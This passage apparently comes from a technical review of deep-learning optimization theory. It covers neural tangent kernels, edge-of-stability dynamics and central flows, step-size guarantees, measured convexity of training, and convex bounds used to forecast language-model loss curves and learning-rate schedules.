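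Supporters of the kernel limit emphasize that it is exact. Lee and colleagues call infinite-width limits unique in describing large networks exactly, and they expect such limits to keep transforming the theory. The kernel also reproduces some effects of architecture. In Arora and colleagues' experiments, pooling helped both kernels and networks. Kernels fitted to only 2,000 images ranked the architectures much as the full experiments did, so a small kernel computation might help researchers choose a network before training it. Lee and colleagues also found that early stopping acts much like adding a constant to the diagonal of the kernel matrix.

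*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) disputes the term "lazy". It shows that as the width m grows, the movement of each hidden neuron shrinks toward zero but the hidden layer as a whole keeps moving, because m changes of size 1/√m form a vector of length about 1. The paper presents the closed-form solution as a useful tool for studying depth, and does not argue that this regime outperforms scalings with more feature learning.

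*Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents the opposing view, deriving the kernel in three lines and calling it clearly fundamental. The objection is that changes inside the network during training do not affect a frozen kernel, so it "cannot be the crux of deep learning". Both sides can accept the same measurements but disagree about how much a solvable limit is worth when it leaves out the changes that seem to give deep networks their advantage.

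### Step sizes above the classical limit

Wide-network proofs for gradient descent also require small steps, which is a severe restriction on standard architectures. Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG network with batch normalisation on all of CIFAR-10, following gradient flow as closely as they could, and the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To stay below the classical limit of 2 divided by the sharpness throughout training, gradient descent would need a step size under about 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, which exceeds that limit once the sharpness passes 12.5, the same network finished training in 329 steps.

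The same behaviour appeared in fully connected and convolutional networks with several activations, in a ResNet and in a transformer trained on text. Momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to the current one, changes the threshold. In the most common version the threshold is (2 + 2β)/η, or 3.8/η for β = 0.9, and the sharpness rose to that value instead.

One experiment shows that the step size itself limits the sharpness. Cohen and colleagues trained with η = 2/200 until the sharpness hovered around 200, then reduced η to 2/300. The sharpness immediately started rising and stopped only when training returned to the edge of stability.

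Setting the step size to one over the current sharpness makes the loss fall at every step, but training was much faster with a fixed step size of one over the initial sharpness, even though the loss often rose from one step to the next.

Theorems that guarantee that the loss falls at every step cannot apply at these step sizes. Cohen and colleagues give the 2019 theorem of Allen-Zhu, Li and Song for deep networks as an example. The large-step theorems avoid this problem, but even the 1/T² rate of Emmanouilidis and colleagues covers only separable data and linear or two-layer networks.

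The precise 2/η rule applies only to full-batch gradient descent. With small random batches, the sharpness does not always settle at a fixed value, although larger steps and smaller batches tend to keep it lower.

### The average path

Why does training not diverge once the sharpness passes 2/η? The 2022 paper on self-stabilisation by Damian, Nichani and Lee found the answer in the third-order terms of the loss. Suppose the weights oscillate around a point w̄ along the sharpest direction u, with current displacement x, and let S be the sharpness. Then

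∇f(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇f(w̄) + xS(w̄)u + ½x²∇S(w̄).

The middle term drives the oscillation. The last term has the same sign on both sides of the valley, so every step also moves the weights a little towards lower sharpness. As the oscillation grows, this push strengthens until the sharpness drops below 2/η and the oscillation shrinks.

Following each oscillation is hard, especially when several directions are unstable at once. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, average over them instead. The displacement x averages to zero, but x² averages to some positive σ². This gives the path

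dw/dt = −η( ∇f(w) + ½σ²∇S(w) ),

which they call the central flow. They choose σ² so that the sharpness stays at 2/η whenever it would otherwise rise above it. The result is gradient flow with the component along ∇S removed. Along this path the loss never rises. The measured loss is higher by about σ²/η, the contribution of the oscillations, and this part can go up and down.

A two-dimensional example from Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, makes the balance concrete. The loss is ½(y + x)x² − 0.01(x + y), and the step size is 0.3. Along the valley floor x = 0, the sharpness is y, so the threshold is y = 2/0.3 ≈ 6.67. Each step changes y by

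0.3 · (0.01 − x²/2).

While x is small, y drifts upwards. Once y passes the threshold, x oscillates more widely, and y falls whenever x² exceeds 0.02. The rises and falls in y cancel when x² averages 0.02, which means x swings about 0.14 to either side. The central flow stops at y = 6.67, although the loss on the valley floor would keep falling for larger y. The average loss can thus decrease steadily without approaching its lowest value, and the step size determines where the decrease stops.

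The central flow predicts long runs of gradient descent on real networks with good accuracy. For a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10, the central flow stayed close to gradient descent, while ordinary gradient flow kept moving further away. The central flow also correctly predicted the variance of the oscillations.

The derivation is heuristic, however. Berthier recovers the flow as a limit for losses of the form g + εh, where g forms a steep valley, h slopes gently along it and ε goes to zero. The oscillation changes from step to step, the cycles of rising and falling sharpness take about 1/√ε steps (10 for ε = 0.01), and movement along the valley takes about 1/ε steps (100). Because the method does not bound the error, Berthier calls the result a conjecture with strong supporting evidence. Berthier also notes that the flow fails in some artificial examples.

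Two other models keep more detail than the central flow. *Edge Flow* (2026) reproduces how the sharpness overshoots the threshold and then oscillates around it, which the central flow smooths out. *Rod Flow* (2026) follows gradient descent closely on a two-dimensional test problem where the central flow takes a different path. None of these models explains why the sharpness rises in the first place.

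### A guarantee for any depth and width

A theorem that covers all networks has to deal with curvature that grows with the weights. For example, a network with one linear neuron per layer outputs the product w₁w₂⋯w_L at x = 1. Under half the squared loss, the second derivative with respect to w₁ is (w₂⋯w_L)², a polynomial of degree 2L − 2. If every weight is 2, this derivative is 4 for two layers and 262,144 for ten, so the classical limit on the step size is at most 0.5 for two layers and 0.0000076 for ten.

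Mu and Klabjan proved a smoothness bound of the same degree for fully connected networks with smooth activations such as tanh or GELU. The change in the gradient between two sets of weights is at most their distance times a polynomial of degree 2L − 2 in the two weight norms, times a factor that depends on the loss. This leads to the step size

η_t = 1 / ( ρ · (1 + √f(w_t)) · (1 + ‖w_t‖ + … + ‖w_t‖^(2L−2)) ),

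where ρ is a constant. Each step then lowers the loss by at least η_t‖∇f(w_t)‖²/(2L). Since the loss cannot fall below zero, the sum of η_t‖∇f(w_t)‖² over all steps is at most 2L·f(w₀). If s is the sum of the step sizes, some iterate therefore has

‖∇f(w_t)‖² ≤ 2L·f(w₀)/s.

The rate depends on how fast s grows, because the steps shrink if the weights become large. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the weights have moved a distance of at most order √s. The next step size is therefore at least of order 1/s^(L−1), so s^L grows by at least a fixed amount per step. After T steps, s is at least of order T^(1/L), and the smallest squared gradient norm is at most of order 1/T^(1/L). Mu and Klabjan obtain this exponent by a longer argument that bounds the growth of ‖w_t‖^(2L−2).

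The rate gets worse quickly with depth. Ignoring constants, reaching a squared gradient norm of 0.01 takes 10⁴ steps with two layers and 10²⁰ with ten. If the weights stay bounded, a constant step size gives a rate of 1/T at every depth, but the constant then includes the weight bound raised to the power 2L − 2, where L is the number of layers.

The constants are also large, since ρ is at least 2^(2L+3)·L⁵ times the width of the widest layer. For a width of 512, the theorem allows step sizes of at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ with two layers and 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ with ten. With step sizes this small, the loss falls at every step, so the theorem does not describe training at the edge of stability.

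A small gradient also guarantees much less than a small loss, because the gradient is zero even at unwanted stationary points, such as a tanh network with all its weights at zero. The wide-network theorems rule out such points through assumptions about width and initialisation, but Mu and Klabjan's theorem makes neither assumption.

Mu and Klabjan's experiments test the form of the step-size rule, with a tuned constant in place of ρ. On CIFAR-10, networks with layers of 512 GELU neurons trained faster and more stably with this rule than with comparable constant step sizes. To isolate the effect of depth, they also built networks whose layers share one set of weights, so that adding layers does not add parameters. Deeper versions generally trained more slowly, and the eight-layer network was the slowest. This fits the theorem, but they leave open whether depth must slow training in the same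 way in ordinary networks.

The two-layer version was an exception. Its loss fell quickly at first and then levelled off at a higher value than the deeper networks' loss. When Mu and Klabjan trained it for 1,000 epochs instead of 100, the loss appeared to have converged while the weights kept growing, as if gradient descent were approaching a stationary point at infinity.

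## How convex the training of deep networks looks when measured

The distance argument uses convexity only through the inequality ⟨∇f(w), w − v⟩ ≥ f(w) − f(v), for the weights w that training visits and one reference point v. Researchers can therefore check this inequality during an ordinary training run, even though the loss is not convex overall. Other researchers have skipped this check and tested whether bounds from convex theory predict the loss curves of large models. The predictions are more accurate than the measured convexity would suggest.

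### Three tests during training

The convexity gap between w and v is

f(w) − f(v) − ⟨∇f(w), w − v⟩.

The gap is never positive for a convex function, so a single positive gap proves that the loss is not convex. A negative gap only confirms the convexity inequality for that pair of points.

A function with continuous second derivatives is convex exactly when its Hessian has no negative eigenvalue at any point. The size of the most negative eigenvalue at a given point, relative to the largest eigenvalue there, is therefore a measure of local non-convexity.

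Straight-line interpolation covers longer distances by evaluating the loss at points between two sets of weights. Researchers call a rise in the loss above its values at both ends a barrier, which a convex loss cannot have.

Over short distances, the convexity gap measures curvature. After a training step Δ, the gap between the new and old weights is about −½ΔᵀHΔ, where H is the Hessian. Directions of high curvature dominate this quantity. If a step moves 0.01 along a direction with curvature 200 and 0.01 along a direction with curvature −2, the gap is −0.0099, so the loss looks convex along the step even though the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue.

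### Convexity gaps in four training tasks

Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, measured the gap for the language models BERT and GPT-2 and for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. They trained each network with momentum and with AdamW, which adapts the step size for every weight. As a check, they first measured the gap on problems known to be convex, including logistic regression, and it was never positive.

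They used two comparison points. The previous weights test convexity from one step to the next. The final weights of an earlier training run test it over the whole path, and for these they computed the convexity ratio

K = Σ ⟨∇f(w_t), w_t − v⟩ / Σ (f(w_t) − f(v)).

For a convex loss, the ratio K is at least 1. The distance argument works for any positive K, because it bounds the sum in the numerator. With initial distance D, gradient bound G and the best constant step size, the average excess loss after T steps is at most DG/(K√T). K = 0.1 makes this bound ten times larger than K = 1 does, so reaching the same guarantee takes a hundred times as many steps.

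| Task | Average gap to the previous weights | Convexity ratio against final weights |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | negative | above 1 with AdamW, above 0.5 with momentum |
| BERT | changes sign | between 0.1 and 1 |
| GPT-2 | negative | negative |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | positive | similar to GPT-2 |

The distance argument could therefore explain the training of the CIFAR-10 network and, with a much weaker guarantee, of BERT. It could not explain the other two when the final weights are the reference point. GPT-2 looks convex from step to step, but its ratio is negative, which means that the downhill direction pointed, on balance, away from the final weights. Islamov and colleagues had seen the same thing early in the training of an LSTM.

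A negative ratio rules out only the reference point that Tran and colleagues tried. Networks have many equivalent solutions, and the argument requires just one suitable reference point v. But nobody has found one for GPT-2, and the weights from a successful run are the obvious candidate.

Tran and colleagues also found that the gradient after a step usually had a positive inner product with the step, so going further in that direction would have raised the loss. They suggest that training bounces between the walls of a narrow ravine. That would also help explain the negative gaps, since a step across a ravine crosses a region of strong positive curvature. GPT-2 was the exception on its original dataset, but it showed the same pattern once they shuffled the data or used a different text collection.

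### Little negative curvature, but barriers

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, reports Hessian measurements for several image classifiers and a regression network, from experiments first published in 2022. The smallest eigenvalue was almost always negative, but small in magnitude compared with the largest. Yunis also checked the loss along the line between pairs of possible updates from the same weights, and found it convex with probability close to 1 throughout training.

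A small negative eigenvalue can still matter over many steps. Suppose the largest eigenvalue is at the classical limit of 2/η and the most negative one is 1% of that size. Each gradient descent step then multiplies a displacement along the negative direction by 1.02, so the displacement doubles in 35 steps.

Yunis also tested convexity over much longer distances by training one network for a while, making several copies, and finishing each copy's training with the data in a different order. If the copies were made after a short initial phase of training, random weighted averages of their final weights almost always had a lower training loss than the nearest final weights. Random perturbations of the same networks almost always had a higher loss. The final weights were about as far from each other as training had moved them, so this was not just the convexity that any smooth function has near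 a minimum. In one case the convex region spanned more than 300 networks, with no sign that they lay in a space of fewer dimensions.

The initial phase often ended before the loss had halved, but neither the eigenvalues nor the results of the test on pairs of updates changed noticeably when it ended.

Yunis also cites earlier experiments, by Frankle in 2020 and by Vlaar and Frankle in 2022, in which interpolation between early weights and final weights showed large increases in the training loss. Such barriers are compatible with almost no negative curvature along the path, as long as the path bends. For example, take the loss

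50(r − 1)² + ½θ²

in a plane, where r is the distance from the origin and θ is the angle in radians. The circle r = 1 is the floor of a curved valley. Gradient descent with small steps, started on the floor at 120 degrees, follows the circle round to the minimum at θ = 0. Both eigenvalues of the Hessian are positive everywhere on this path. But the loss is 2.2 at the start, 0 at the end and 13 halfway along the straight line between them, because the line cuts through the valley wall.

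If a valley of this kind bends through more than a half-circle, gradient descent at first moves away from its final weights. Successive weights then have negative convexity gaps, but the inner product with the final weights has the wrong sign. Tran and colleagues found this combination for GPT-2. Copies that separate after the bend can still end up in the same convex region.

That region isn't enough to support the distance argument for the whole run, because the argument requires the inequality to hold at the weights all along a training path, and the region contains only the ends of several paths.

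### A convex bound for the last weights

To predict a loss curve, one needs a bound on the current loss instead of the average or the best loss so far. Defazio, Cutkosky and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Linear Decay Learning Rate Schedules and Further Refinements*, proved such a bound for convex losses and any sequence of step sizes η_1, …, η_T. Write S_t for the sum of the step sizes from step t to the end. After simplification, the bound is

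f(w_T) − f(v) ≤ D²/(2S_1) + (G²/2) · ( η_T + Σ η_t²/S_(t+1) ), with t running from 1 to T − 1.

For stochastic gradient descent, the left side is an expectation and G² bounds the mean squared gradient norm.

The first term is small when the step sizes have a large sum. For each step, the second term adds η_t² divided by the sum of all later step sizes. A large step near the end makes the second term large because little movement remains to correct it.

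The proof starts by writing the last loss as the average loss plus corrections. Each correction compares the loss at some step k with the average loss from step k onwards. The distance argument with reference point v bounds the average, and the same argument with w_k in place of v bounds the correction for step k. Convexity therefore has to hold between v and every iterate, and between every pair of iterates. The gaps between successive weights test only a small part of this requirement.

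Bu, Xu and Mao (2026), in *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I*, worked out the leading terms for common schedules, each with its best peak step size. For D = 10 and G = 1 they give:

| Step-size schedule | Bound at T = 10⁴ | Bound at T = 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.30 | 0.037 |
| Constant, then linear decay to zero over the last 20% | 0.22 | 0.022 |
| Cosine-shaped decay to zero | 0.21 | 0.021 |
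| Linear decay to zero | 0.20 | 0.020 |

With a constant step the bound is DG√(ln T/T), and with linear decay it is 2DG/√T. Decay removes the logarithm, so its advantage grows slowly with the length of training. (Including the smaller terms raises the constant-step figures to 0.33 and 0.039.)

Tighter bounds than these exist. A separate proof by Defazio and colleagues halves the bound for linear decay to DG/√T, or 0.10 and 0.010. Zamani and Glineur's exact analysis likewise gives about 0.18 for the best constant step at T = 10⁴. Linear decay still has the smaller bound, which matches the limit for any method built from past gradients.

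Linear decay does well because it resembles averaging. If the weights from all T steps of a constant-step run are averaged, the gradient from step t affects only the weights after that step, so its contribution to the average is scaled by 1 − t/T. Linear decay shrinks the gradient's contribution by exactly the same factor. *Exact Last-Iterate Bounds and Optimal Stepsizes for Proximal Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) extends the result to losses with an added term, such as a penalty on the weights. Linear decay again attains the best possible leading constant among schedules chosen in advance, and it differs from the exact optimum only in smaller terms.

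Defazio and colleagues compared schedules on ten deep learning tasks and found that linear decay after a short warm-up was the best standard schedule overall. On ImageNet its test error was 23.1%, compared with 33.0% for a constant step size. They also derived schedules by minimising their bound using gradient norms recorded in an earlier run. When the early gradients are large, these schedules start with small steps, which produces the warm-up that practitioners had previously added by trial and error.

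### Language-model schedules

Many language models are trained with a constant step size followed by a short cooldown to zero. The loss falls slowly during the constant phase and drops suddenly when the cooldown begins. Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, found the same drop in a bound from convex optimization theory.

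In the example with D = 10 and G = 1, the best peak step size for 10,000 steps with a cooldown over the last 2,000 is about 0.051. The bound is 0.39 after 8,000 steps. Another 2,000 steps of the same size would lower it only to 0.37, while the cooldown lowers it to 0.22. During the cooldown, the steps shrink enough that they no longer add error faster than the remaining movement can remove it. The usual bound on the best loss so far does not reproduce the shape of the measured curves.

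The measured loss curves of a Llama-type language model with 210 million parameters closely resembled the bound. The bound also correctly predicts that the best peak step size for cosine decay is about twice that for a constant phase with a 20% cooldown. Such predictions do not require knowing the constants D and G, because they cancel in the ratio of two step sizes.

Schaipp and colleagues used this to choose step sizes for longer runs after tuning one for 50,000 steps. The bound gave a multiplier of 0.525 for a run twice as long and 0.375 for one four times as long. Rescaling the step size this way reduced the validation loss by about 0.01, which would otherwise have required 6 to 7% more training. They also predicted that the best peak step size for linear decay would be about twice the best for a 20% cooldown. A grid of runs with a 124-million-parameter model confirmed this almost exactly,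 and the final loss fell from 2.966 to 2.954.

Schaipp and colleagues reproduced the drop on a convex problem with two variables, where the loss was the largest of 20 absolute errors, so the drop does not depend on non-convexity or on network architecture. The bound has a clear drop only if the gradient norms do not shrink towards zero. Kinks in the loss or random gradient noise can keep the norms large, and both can occur without a neural network.

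The theorem covers stochastic gradient descent on convex losses, but the language models were trained with AdamW on a non-convex loss. Schaipp and colleagues state that they have no explanation for the agreement. The agreement is also notable because an upper bound can be far above the actual loss. On a smooth convex problem with strong curvature, for example, gradient descent can converge exponentially fast, so a bound of order 1/√T would be true but would predict the loss poorly. The agreement suggests that large models train at a rate close to the worst case for convex losses with kinks or noise.

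### Fitting the bound to loss curves

Bu, Xu and Mao turned the bound into a forecasting formula. They replaced the lowest loss, D and G with three constants, and the inequality with an approximate equality. For each training run, they fitted the constants to half of the iterations and used them to predict the other half.

They did this for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet and for a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, with several optimisers and schedules. After a short initial period, the formula accounted for at least 95% of the variance in the loss (R² ≥ 0.95). One schedule raised and lowered the step size in five cycles, and the predicted loss rose and fell with it. This is a harder test than a steadily falling curve, which many three-parameter formulas could fit.

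If the peak step size shrinks like 1/√T, the formula for the loss at the end of training simplifies to a floor plus a constant divided by √T. Bu, Xu and Mao tested this on 240 GPT-2 runs of 100 to 500,000 steps. The formula fit well for runs longer than about 2,500 steps, and it extrapolated to runs about 80 times longer than those used to fit it. It also held for a model 70 times larger, with 7 billion parameters, when they reused the step-size constant from the small model. The floor and the slope of the loss against 1/√T differ between model sizes, so the step size transfers more directly than the loss does.

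The good fit of Bu, Xu and Mao's formula does not show that the convexity assumptions hold. Tran and colleagues tested the same two kinds of network on similar tasks. Their ResNet-18 failed both tests on ImageNet, and their GPT-2 failed the test against the final weights. This suggests that the formula can fit even when the inequality behind it fails, although the training settings differed, so the weights may have followed different paths.

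Bu, Xu and Mao acknowledge that the fitted constants also no longer have their original meaning. In the convex bound, the floor is the lowest attainable loss, which cannot depend on batch size. But in one of their comparisons, reducing the batch size from 512 to 64 raised the fitted floor from 2.83 to 2.97. D and G likewise no longer correspond to a measurable distance and gradient norm.

Other formulas fit similar data. Bu, Xu and Mao reanalysed the final losses of language models with 74 million to 12.6 billion parameters from Chinchilla, a 2022 study. For each model size, they fitted the loss as a straight line in one over the square root of the amount of data, with an R² of at least 0.978. But Schaipp and colleagues quote a 2024 fit to the same study in which the part of the loss that depends on data is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.366, instead of −0.5. If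 the amount of data grows a hundredfold, that part shrinks by a factor of 5.4 with an exponent of −0.366 and by a factor of 10 with −0.5.

Evidence on step sizes is also mixed. In convex theory, the recommended peak step size is proportional to 1/√T for a run of length T. Bu, Xu and Mao list earlier empirical rules that make it proportional to 1/T^p, with p between 0.125 and 0.70. For a run a hundred times longer, these rules divide the step size by 1.8 to 25, compared with 10 for the convex rule. Bu, Xu and Mao's own predictions of test loss also fail when a network overfits badly. A ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 for hundreds of passes through the data matched the predicted training loss but not the predicted test loss.

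Many different weights can have the same loss, so the bound on f(w_T) would not identify the solution even if it predicted the loss exactly. Yunis compared networks that came from the same convex region and had not fitted their training data perfectly. The share of training examples that all of them classified correctly was much smaller than the accuracy of any one network, so networks can reach similar losses while making different mistakes.

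### Forecasts for larger models

*Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026) combines convex theory with two empirical regularities. The first is the scaling law, which predicts a large model's final loss from the amount of computation. The second is that the loss curves of different models nearly coincide after rescaling if the models have the same ratio of training data to model size. Convex theory gives a formula for the shared curve, with three fitted coefficients, and a reason to leave out an initial stretch of training.

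Using runs with 1.18 to 4.16 billion parameters, they forecast the whole loss curve of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5%, though the fitted starting point excluded the first 372 steps. They also forecast the training of Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and used about 130 times as much computation as the smaller models in the fit. This fit included three early checkpoints of MAI-Base-2, and the law for its final loss came from Microsoft. On checkpoints they had not used, the error averaged 0.34% and was at most 0.68%.

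These forecasts are impressive but only indirect evidence for convexity. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the shared curve was the average of the smaller models' rescaled curves, so the forecast did not need the convex formula. The curves also coincide under step sizes that convex theory does not recommend. In a public collection of models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, the peak step size shrank like 1/T instead of 1/√T, yet the average error on the dataset that Bu, Han and colleagues examined most closely was only 0.31% to 1.32%, depending on the validation text.

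The same kind of rescaling works for benchmark scores and weight norms, which the convex bound does not cover. Whatever makes large training runs regular therefore seems to affect more than the properties that convex theory describes.
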